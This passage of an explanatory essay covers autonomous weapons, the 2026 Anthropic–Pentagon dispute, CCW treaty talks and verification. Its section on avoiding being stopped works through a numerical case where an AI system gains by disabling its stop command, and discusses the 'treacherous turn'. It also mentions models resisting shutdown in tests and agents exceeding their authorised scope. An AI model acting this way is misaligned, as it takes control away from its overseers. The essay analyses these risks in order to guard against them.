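So the better software does 50 times as much wrongful damage before the army finds its first mistake, partly because its mistakes are rarer and therefore harder to find. To get back to five, the army would have to examine 1,000 attacks a week. It would find mistakes sooner by following up survivors' complaints than by checking attacks at random, but survivors behind enemy lines may have nobody to complain to.

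Because the weapons share software, they could also make mistakes all at once, as with the robots at the checkpoints. And if they carry out a week's attacks in an hour, no investigation will finish in time to prevent any of those attacks.

### When a general-purpose model plans the mission

Most of the software in today's drones does one job, such as recognising vehicles. A general-purpose model, like those behind chatbots, can take an order in ordinary words and work out the steps itself. If a commander told it to stop supplies reaching a stretch of the front, it could choose which roads to watch, assign drones to them, and change the plan when a bridge it had counted as destroyed turned out to be standing.

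In 2024 Vinicius Goecks and Nicholas Waytowich, of the US Army's research laboratory, had GPT models plan battles in a military version of the video game *StarCraft II*. The models planned very quickly and did well at the mission, but they lost more of their own troops than some other AI agents did. Human officers told to take a bridge usually know roughly how many lives it is worth, but the order doesn't include that information, so a model has to get it from somewhere else.

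This kind of mistake is much harder to test for than a misidentified tractor. Testers can show an image recogniser 10,000 photographs and count the wrong answers. They have no list of right answers for an order like "stop supplies reaching the front", because it is unclear whether the order covers, for example, a bakery van on its way to a town just behind the lines.

A person who approves each attack may not catch the mistake either. Suppose the model proposes attacking forty lorries, one after another, and an officer correctly confirms that each is an enemy supply lorry. But those lorries are also the only ones bringing food to the town. The drones are only semi-autonomous by the usual definition, because a human approves each attack, even though the army has left the purpose of the attacks to the model.

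A model directing a swarm could also spread one misunderstanding to a thousand drones at once, and it would replace the staff officers who might have questioned the order. But the most capable models run on large computers that no small drone can carry. Drones that take orders from such a model need a radio link, which an enemy can jam and their own side can cut. Cutting it would stop new orders but wouldn't necessarily recall drones that had already received theirs. Smaller models can run on board, but they are less capable.

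More capable software could also prevent harm. It might notice that a building listed as a barracks has a playground, ask the commander whether he means to hit it, or refuse to fire on a crowd of protesters. A module that only matches patches of video can't do any of this. But language models also tended to escalate in simulated crises, so broad knowledge doesn't guarantee good judgment. And in several incidents in 2026, AI agents went beyond the scope their operators had authorised. We can't infer from these incidents how often a military model would do the same, but exceeding a task matters much more when the task involves weapons.

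### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, publicly disputed whether such models are ready for weapons. The Pentagon began using Claude in military operations in 2024, according to a court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation of Claude* (2026). In September 2025 the Pentagon insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, which summarises the company's court petition.

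Anthropic's chief executive explained the refusal in February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He stressed that the company wanted to help defend the United States and that the military already used Claude for work such as intelligence analysis and simulation. He called the partially autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital to the defence of democracy, and accepted that even fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense". But he wrote that frontier AI systems were not yet reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, and that using them this way would put American troops and civilians at risk. He said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to improve reliability, and that the Pentagon had not accepted.

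The government's case was mostly about who should decide. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes Todd Blanche, a senior Justice Department official, as saying that the armed forces need full access to any model in their sensitive systems, and that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, explained the practical worry more carefully for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. He granted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objected to a supplier of essential software keeping control over lawful uses of it, because commanders then can't be certain what it will do.

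The two sides are mostly addressing different questions. An elected government has a better claim than a company to decide how its country fights, and nobody wants software that stops working in the middle of a battle, but neither point shows that the software is reliable. The Pentagon's own directive requires realistic testing before anyone fields an autonomous weapon, so a manufacturer's warning that its product isn't ready should carry some weight in that process. Neither side has published tests of Claude in a weapon. The Pentagon says its AI doesn't select targets autonomously, so the quarrel seems to have been about permission for future weapons. Permission for "all lawful uses" would be broad, because American policy doesn't prohibit autonomous weapons.

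The government went much further than ending a contract. On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth told his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Hegseth also announced that defence contractors could not work with Anthropic. The formal letter was apparently narrower. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei read it as covering only the use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department.

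Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws, and the courts reached opposite results. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the department had violated the company's right to free speech. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), she described the government's evidence for its actions as "slim".

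An appeals court in Washington had already declined in April to suspend the other designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the judges weighed a contained financial loss to one company against interfering with the supply of military AI during a war. On 25 September the same court upheld that designation by two votes to one. Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority saw no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the law depends on what the company does, not why. The majority also held that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to block tasks the Pentagon considered necessary. The ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it on Pentagon work,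 though other agencies may still use it.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, wrote that a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed rulings in the government's favour in three major cases since 2018. Neither court's ruling settled whether a model like Claude could safely run a weapon.

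OpenAI accepted looser terms in its own agreement with the Pentagon at the end of February. The agreement allowed all lawful purposes, and the company said its models would not independently direct autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. This restriction is narrower than Anthropic's ban was, because current policy doesn't require a person to approve each attack and the Pentagon can change its policy. Google had dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons a year earlier. One company's refusal therefore can't keep general-purpose models out of weapons for long if its competitors are willing to supply them.

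Anthropic's objection is also temporary. If fully autonomous weapons are wrong only because today's models are unreliable, the objection disappears once the models improve. People who think no machine should decide to kill would still object, but for anyone who shares Amodei's reasoning, better AI is a reason to give weapons more independence.

### Why a capable system might avoid being stopped

More capable AI might also try to keep people from switching it off, which is the danger behind the off-switch game. A system with a goal has a reason to do this, even if it doesn't fear death or dislike people, because it is more likely to achieve the goal if it stays on. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, because the same intermediate steps are useful for very different goals. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out an early version of this argument in 2008.

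Suppose an army tells a system to keep a road closed for a month. The system has a 90 percent chance of succeeding if it is left running, but there is a 20 percent chance that the commander will end the mission early. If the system allows this, its chance of success is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 percent. It could instead try to disable the stop command, but if the attempt fails, its operators will shut it down at once. If the attempt has a 50 percent chance of failing, resisting lowers the system's chance of success to 45 percent, so it does better to obey. If the attempt has only a 5 percent chance of failing, resisting raises its chance of success to about 86 percent.

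In this example, resisting serves the system's goal better than complying whenever an attempt is less likely to fail than the commander is to stop the mission. Greater capability makes failure less likely, so a system could behave perfectly while it was weak and stop doing so once it was strong, without any change in its goal. *The AI Risk Spectrum* calls this a treacherous turn. Tests on a weak version would then be a poor guide to how a strong one would behave.

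An AI system might not resist being shut down, for several reasons. A system whose task ends in ten minutes gains little by resisting, and designers can make accepting a stop command part of the goal. A system that is unsure what its operator wants may do better to wait for the operator's decision, as in the off-switch game. It is also unclear how far today's models pursue stable goals, since much of what they do depends on how their instructions are worded. Some models have resisted shutdown in tests, which makes the concern harder to dismiss as pure theory, but these tests don't show that a model would resist in ordinary use or that it would succeed.

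If such a system resisted being stopped, arming it would let it hurt the people sent to stop it, though the weapons wouldn't give it the motive to resist. Its designers also have good military reasons to make it hide, survive jamming and keep operating without contact, and each of those abilities would be just as useful against its owner. Secrecy adds to the problem because fewer outsiders can examine a classified weapon than a public chatbot. An army could reduce the danger by keeping the software that plans separate from the software that fires, and by giving only people the means to rearm the weapon.

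### How much harm could it do?

In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Timothy Dubber and Seth Lazar argue that an AI agent that attacks computer networks would not need superhuman intelligence to be dangerous. They think that researchers who worry about killer robots are focusing on the wrong threat. A single rogue weapon would run out of fuel and ammunition, so they compare it to an industrial accident. A cyber agent needs no fuel, ammunition or repairs, and it can copy itself, so switching off one copy may leave the others running.

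This is a good reply to the fear of a single drone that does not return when recalled. It works less well when software directs a whole arsenal, because the planning system can keep running after its drones are used up. But people still have to charge, load and launch those drones, and they can stop once they realise what is happening. The physical limit therefore depends on how much of the supply chain still needs people. If factories, depots and launchers ran without them, an armed system would have many of the advantages that Dubber and Lazar attribute to software.

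The most detailed estimate of the worst case comes from Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*. They doubt that autonomous weapons will soon kill a million people, partly because of cost. They cite an estimate by Anthony Aguirre, one of Russell's co-authors, that an attack causing 100,000 casualties might cost $40 million. He assumes that each drone costs $100 and that half succeed, then doubles the total to cover delivery. An American B61 nuclear bomb costs about $4.9 million, and the bomber that carries it costs another $42 million. A state that already has nuclear weapons would save little or nothing by switching to drones.

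Aguirre's figure is also optimistic for the attacker. With the illustrative values used earlier and drones at $1,000 each, killing 100,000 people would take 1.3 million drones and cost $1.3 billion.

The argument from production has held up less well. Maas and colleagues relied on a 2019 forecast that the world would buy about 2,000 attack drones in the following decade. Ukraine alone has since bought around two million drones in a year. Most of these are small and cheap, and the forecast was probably about larger aircraft, but the mass-killing scenario requires small, cheap drones. Maas and colleagues did write that states might greatly increase production if they expected to fight an equal rival rather than insurgents, which is roughly what happened.

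Better AI would raise these death tolls surprisingly little. Even if every drone got past the defences and found someone, the earlier formula would give a toll less than seven times higher, and killing a million people would still take about two million drones. Improvements in AI seem more dangerous where they lead governments to delegate more to it, or where they affect nuclear weapons, which Maas and colleagues consider a much more likely route to a global catastrophe.

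Maas and colleagues count an event as a global catastrophe only if it causes deaths in several regions. Their definition therefore also excludes a government using autonomous weapons to kill a million of its own citizens within one country. They list mass repression and genocide among the cases that need more research. They also deliberately leave out future AI that could match people at most tasks, but warn that its risks could be especially significant if militaries used it.

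## Can international rules keep these weapons under human control?

Governments decide how much to delegate to AI partly based on what they expect their rivals to do, and a treaty could restrain them all at once. The most widely supported proposal would ban the autonomous weapons that would be hardest to use lawfully and place limits on the rest.

The Red Cross (ICRC) has set out the clearest version of such rules. Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* reports that the ICRC wants to ban "unpredictable" autonomous weapons, whose effects nobody can adequately foresee or control, and "anti-personnel" ones, which attack people directly. Since 2021 the ICRC has also proposed limits on all other autonomous weapons. They could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and missile launchers. This would rule out attacking a lorry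 full of shells, which is a lawful target only because of its cargo, since a camera can't detect what is inside. Operators would have to confine each weapon to a certain area and time, keep it away from civilians, and be able to step in and deactivate it.

| Weapon | Under the two-part proposal |
|---|---|
| Phalanx gun firing at missiles | Allowed, with a crew watching |
| Harpy searching for radars | Allowed only with a narrow search area and some form of supervision, which it now lacks |
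| Sentry gun that shoots at anything moving | Banned, because it would shoot people |
| Quadcopters near Chasiv Yar, if they hunted soldiers as their supplier claims | Banned |
| Drone over Zaporizhzhia, if its software picked a propane tank | Not banned as a type, but a propane tank isn't a permitted target |
| Drone whose pilot picks the target | Not covered |

Armies would give up a lot under the ban on targeting people, since enemy soldiers are lawful targets. A drone could strike a tank with three men inside, but not the same three men walking beside it. Supporters can answer that software may recognise a tank fairly reliably, but that telling whether a man is fighting, surrendering or farming depends on what he is doing and why. But Russian assault troops in Ukraine often advance on foot or on motorbikes, so the ban would rule out one of the uses that Ukraine, which is short of soldiers,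 might want most.

### What the rules would and wouldn't prevent

The ban on targeting people is the rule most relevant to mass killing. If armies couldn't lawfully buy drones that find and attack people on their own, factories would have no reason to install the software for this on millions of drones, and a thief who stole a thousand drones would have to write and test it himself. However, the ban doesn't cover the drones themselves. Ukraine buys about two million a year, nearly all of them piloted and so legal under the proposal, and a government could convert such a stock with a software update. Limits on time and area would do little to prevent a massacre, because an attacker would need only a few minutes over one district.

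A new protocol to the CCW would probably also fail to cover a ruler's use of autonomous weapons against protesters. The convention covers wars between states and, since an amendment in 2001, civil wars, but it expressly excludes riots and other internal disturbances. The protocol's drafters could widen that scope, or states could write a separate treaty that covers policing.

The ban would do little to prevent an accidental war, because it still lets weapons attack warships, radars and launchers, and such a war would most likely begin with a clash over one of these. Limiting where the weapons can operate would help more, for example by keeping armed drone boats out of a disputed strait. Requiring a person to approve the first shot would also help more, because a supervisor who can only veto an attack may not react in time.

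For weapons that are hard to switch off, the useful rule is the limit on how long they can operate, because a timer can shut them down without a radio link. Restricting the targets makes a runaway weapon less dangerous but doesn't stop it.

As AI improves, a ban on unpredictable weapons covers fewer of them. Once a weapon recognises tanks reliably, the ban may no longer cover it, even if the weapon has also begun to choose which roads to watch. A ban on targeting people applies however good the software gets. Requiring lawyers to review a weapon again after each major update would also help. But neither of the proposed bans covers software that only advises people, so they would not have protected the school in Minab.

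### The talks of autumn 2026

The CCW's expert group worked on its text for three years, including 30 days of formal meetings, and adopted it on the night of 4 September. The text defines the weapons and affirms that the existing laws of war apply to them, and that complying with those laws requires control and human judgment. It also lists ways to reduce risks and affirms that people remain responsible for what the weapons do. The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, called it "a monumental result" at a preparatory meeting the following week, according to a machine-made United Nations transcript.

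Other delegates at that meeting described what they had given up. Brazil said the final version no longer mentioned the need for the weapons to be reliable and predictable and for people to be able to trace how they were used, as every earlier version had. Norway regretted losing a requirement that a person authorise major changes to a weapon's mission or targets, and Ireland regretted losing legal reviews after modifications. Austria blamed "a few delegations" for bringing fundamental changes at the last minute. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that Stop Killer Robots accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the agreement.

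The text also omits both of the bans the ICRC proposed, although the ICRC said they had broad support. The text keeps the two-part structure, but in the ICRC's view it mostly restates general principles instead of setting out what designers and soldiers should do. The dropped provisions on updates and changing missions would also matter most as the software becomes more capable.

In October the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and includes every UN member, voted on the question. The table compares that vote with earlier ones in the full Assembly, using figures from Human Rights Watch (2024), the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) and Excélsior.

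| Vote | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Assembly, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| Full Assembly, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 |
| First Committee, 29 October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 |

Support has barely changed, but the resolutions have become more demanding. The 2024 resolution created a forum for discussion, while the 2026 one urged states to negotiate rules. The opposition is also more powerful now. In 2024, Russia, Belarus and North Korea were the only states to vote against. By 2026 the United States and Israel had joined them, and China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among the states that abstained. General Assembly resolutions aren't binding, and a state can vote for negotiations without supporting the ICRC's two bans.

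The CCW's Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots had asked it for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol, and seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, pushed for the same timetable. The United States had proposed a five-year process towards a non-binding instrument.

The conference overran and ended early on Saturday 21 November. It gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), relaying a report in The Guardian, calls the outcome a collapse. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible, according to Anews. Beatrice Fihn of the advocacy group Lex International told reporters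 it meant "pushing the can down the road for two more years", according to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026).

The new mandate is a small step forward. The old one, quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), required only "a set of elements of an instrument". The experts must now produce the instrument itself and recommend in 2028 whether it should be legally binding. But they still work by consensus, so any one of the convention's 128 members can block a binding text then, as some did in 2026.

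### What governments and campaigners want

Russia's delegate told the September meeting that human control is important for obeying the laws of war, but that its forms and methods "should be left up to states to decide". In practice, this would let each army decide whether it was complying. He wanted the expert group to "remain a forum for discussions". The United Nations transcript of the meeting's first day shows that Russia's delegate also insisted that outside organisations must not make accusations against member states. Excélsior reports that Russia wanted to stop the European Union from denouncing the war in Ukraine at the November conference. Procedural disputes then prevented that conference from reviewing how states had applied the convention's existing rules.

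The United States praised the September text and asked for more work on how existing law applies to the weapons. It expected this work to need "almost certainly a multi-year mandate", with subgroups on legal and technical questions. It also wanted states to share information voluntarily about how they apply the law. This programme is more detailed than Russia's, but it wouldn't forbid anything the law now allows.

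India's ambassador said that countries live in "different security realities" and warned against stigmatising new technology or impeding legitimate research. India would support further deliberations, including a chance for states to compare how they apply the agreed elements at home. Israel's delegate said much less, stressing that the text "does not prejudge the nature" of its recommendations and promising to continue constructive discussion.

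Lex International counts these four states among the main opponents of negotiations, according to News.at's *UN-Konferenz in Genf entscheidet bis Freitag, wie es bei Killerrobotern weitergeht*. Turkey also objected in September, saying the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument. China supports new rules in general but wants to wait until conditions have "matured", which a French analyst quoted by Excélsior sees as calculated ambiguity.

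Ukraine's position is less clear. The Ukrainian news site LB.ua, also citing The Guardian, lists it among the states that supported a protocol or would have accepted one, which could mean anything from strong support to reluctant acceptance. If Ukraine did back a protocol, it was prepared to consider limits on weapons it is testing during a war.

The ICRC argues that the experts have finished their work and that states should now write the treaty. Its delegate told the September meeting that the old mandate was "finished, concluded, finalised and done". After the November conference, the ICRC regretted the missed opportunity. Stop Killer Robots wants to prohibit weapons that target people or that nobody can meaningfully control, and to restrict the others. Its director, Nicole van Rooijen, said that postponing a binding instrument "puts civilians and humanity at risk", according to Anews.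 The campaign counted more than 95 countries that spoke in favour of a treaty at the conference.

### Checking a rule about software

Even if every state signed a treaty requiring human control, it would be hard to tell which ones were complying. Two otherwise identical drones could differ by one line in a settings file that determines whether a pilot must approve each target. Their owner could change that line before an inspection and change it back afterward. Nuclear inspectors, by contrast, can count missiles and measure uranium, which a software change can't hide.

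Letting an inspector read the code wouldn't solve this, and governments are unlikely to allow it anyway. On the expert group's last day, Turkey said for the record that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data, according to a United Nations transcript. An inspector who knew how a drone recognises tanks might also learn how to disguise tanks from it.

Inspectors could instead check the attacks. Each weapon system would record who approved a target, when, and what the camera showed. The army would keep the record secret but promptly send an international body the record's hash, a short code computed from the file. After a suspicious strike, the body could demand the record and check it against the hash. The two would no longer match if anyone had altered the file, so the army couldn't invent an approval afterwards. The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen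 Altmann proposed a scheme of this kind in 2013. The times in the records would also show whether officers had spent 20 seconds or 20 minutes on each target.

Random checks could find violations that nobody had reported. If an army made 10,000 attacks and 100 lacked human approval, inspectors who examined 200 records at random would have about an 87 percent chance of finding at least one violation. But that assumes the records are truthful. An army could program its software to enter a lieutenant's name automatically, or leave the illegal attacks out of the records. A missing record would be suspicious if investigators could prove whose drone made the attack, which isn't easy when both sides fly similar drones.

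Checks don't have to be perfect to deter cheating. In the ten-round game described earlier, a state that cheats from the start comes out ahead only if it goes undetected for more than five rounds. Checks that usually exposed cheating within three or four rounds would make restraint the better choice. But a real war may not last ten rounds, and a government that expects to lose within a month won't worry much about being caught a year later.

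Another approach is to regulate features of a weapon that people can see. The drones that attacked Zaporizhzhia had no antennas for reaching an operator, so if every armed drone had been required to carry a radio, the wreckage alone would have shown a violation. But an army could fit a radio and never use it, and the rule would also prohibit drones without radios that only fly to coordinates an officer has entered. Compliance with limits on battery size or range is harder to fake. Those limits would reduce how far a weapon could travel, but they wouldn't ensure that a person had approved its target.

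### Blinding lasers and landmines

Most laws of war have no inspectors, yet some work reasonably well. In 1995 the CCW's members banned lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, without providing for inspections. The line between legal and illegal lasers is nearly as hard to draw as one that depends on a software setting, because armies kept lasers for measuring distances and dazzling pilots, some of which can blind at close range or high power. Yet the United States cancelled a laser programme that year, and China joined the ban in 1998, although a Chinese company had been advertising a portable blinding laser. No army is known to have used such weapons on a large scale since.

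However, the ban on blinding lasers deprived armies of very little, because a soldier who can aim a laser at an enemy's eyes can usually shoot him instead. A drone that keeps attacking when its signal is jammed does something a piloted drone can't, so states would be much more tempted to cheat on a ban. The ban on unpredictable weapons is the most similar to the laser ban, because no commander wants a weapon whose behavior he can't predict, though states would still disagree about which weapons are unpredictable.

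Landmines are a harder test because armies did want them. When the CCW's 1996 rules on self-deactivating mines disappointed campaigners, sympathetic governments negotiated a separate treaty banning all anti-personnel mines. The United States, Russia, China and India did not join. Even so, members destroyed more than 55 million mines, and recorded casualties from mines and other leftover explosives fell from over 9,000 in 1999 to under 4,000 in 2013. Even the United States hardly used anti-personnel mines in the three decades after the 1991 Gulf War. A treaty can therefore change what armies do even if the great powers don't join, and to some extent it can change what the great powers do too.

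Russia's invasion of Ukraine showed the limits of that success. Russia laid mines on a huge scale, and in 2024 the United States agreed to send anti-personnel mines to Ukraine. Recorded casualties worldwide passed 6,000 that year. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, left the treaty between December 2025 and February 2026. Ukraine, which can't leave while it is at war, announced that it was suspending its obligations. States with the most reason to fear an invasion would probably be the first to abandon limits on autonomous weapons too. They could do it faster, because a country with a million piloted drones may need only new software to make them autonomous, whereas replacing destroyed mines takes a factory or a supplier.

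The mine ban is also relevant to where states should negotiate. At the September meeting, Singapore argued that a binding treaty would "hardly be considered effective" if the states with significant capabilities stayed outside it, and South Africa warned that several parallel forums would deepen divisions. The mine ban suggests that Singapore's objection is too strong, although a treaty without Russia would offer Ukraine little reassurance.

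Before the conference, Stop Killer Robots (2026) had suggested getting round a blocked mandate by making a formal proposal under the convention itself. Panama also wanted to explore Article 8 of the CCW. It lets a majority of members, if they number at least 18, call a conference on a new protocol. But that conference would have to adopt the protocol the way states adopted the original convention, by consensus, so a determined opponent could probably still block it. The General Assembly can start negotiations by a vote. That would get a treaty written sooner, but probably without the signatures of the states that voted against.

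### Agreements short of a treaty

States can reduce some dangers without a treaty on autonomous weapons. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that their ships and aircraft would not stage mock attacks on each other at sea, and their navies met regularly to go over complaints. In 2014, 21 navies, including those of the United States and China, adopted a voluntary code that advises ships not to point guns, missiles or fire-control radars at one another. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed in 2021 that states agree on similar rules for autonomous systems.

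Such rules could have prevented the imaginary battle in the strait, which began when a boat switched on its fire-control radar at 500 metres. If both navies had programmed their boats to keep 1,000 metres apart, the boats would have turned away before they got that close. If the navies had also agreed not to aim fire-control radars at each other in peacetime, a navigation error would not have led to the first shot. Each boat can measure the distance and detect the radar, so neither navy has to see the other's code. The rules apply only in peacetime, but an accidental war would have to start in peacetime.

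A hotline helps at a later stage. It can't stop boats that fight for two minutes, but it could let two presidents talk before they send the rest of their fleets. Washington and Moscow set one up in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis had shown how slowly their messages travelled. Each president would still have to believe the other's explanation. Regular contact beforehand might make an honest explanation easier to recognise, and the voluntary exchanges that the United States proposed in September could help with that. India wants something similar, so two of the main opponents of a treaty already support such exchanges.

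The United States also launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but not China, India or Russia, whose army is one of the two with the most recent experience of using AI-guided drones against each other. Governments that endorse it promise to review their weapons' legality, test them properly, train the people who use them, and keep the ability to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. An army that does all this will have fewer accidents. But the declaration isn't legally binding, bans no weapons and has no inspectors.

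The first version of the declaration also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the final version left that out. The United States, Britain and France had made the same commitment in 2022, and Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the principle in 2024. Human control over nuclear weapons is probably the easiest limit for rivals to accept, because no leader wants software to start a nuclear war without their approval. Compliance is hard to verify, but a state gains little by cheating.

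A promise to leave the launch decision to a human doesn't guarantee that the human will be well informed. A president who has six minutes to respond to a false warning from an AI system is still formally in control. Stanislav Petrov doubted a Soviet missile warning in 1983 partly because it showed only five missiles, but a more sophisticated system might have given him a convincing reason why the Americans would fire so few. To deal with this, nuclear powers would have to agree on how they check warnings as well as on who gives the order. They could, for instance, require two independent kinds of sensor to detect an attack before anyone acts on it.
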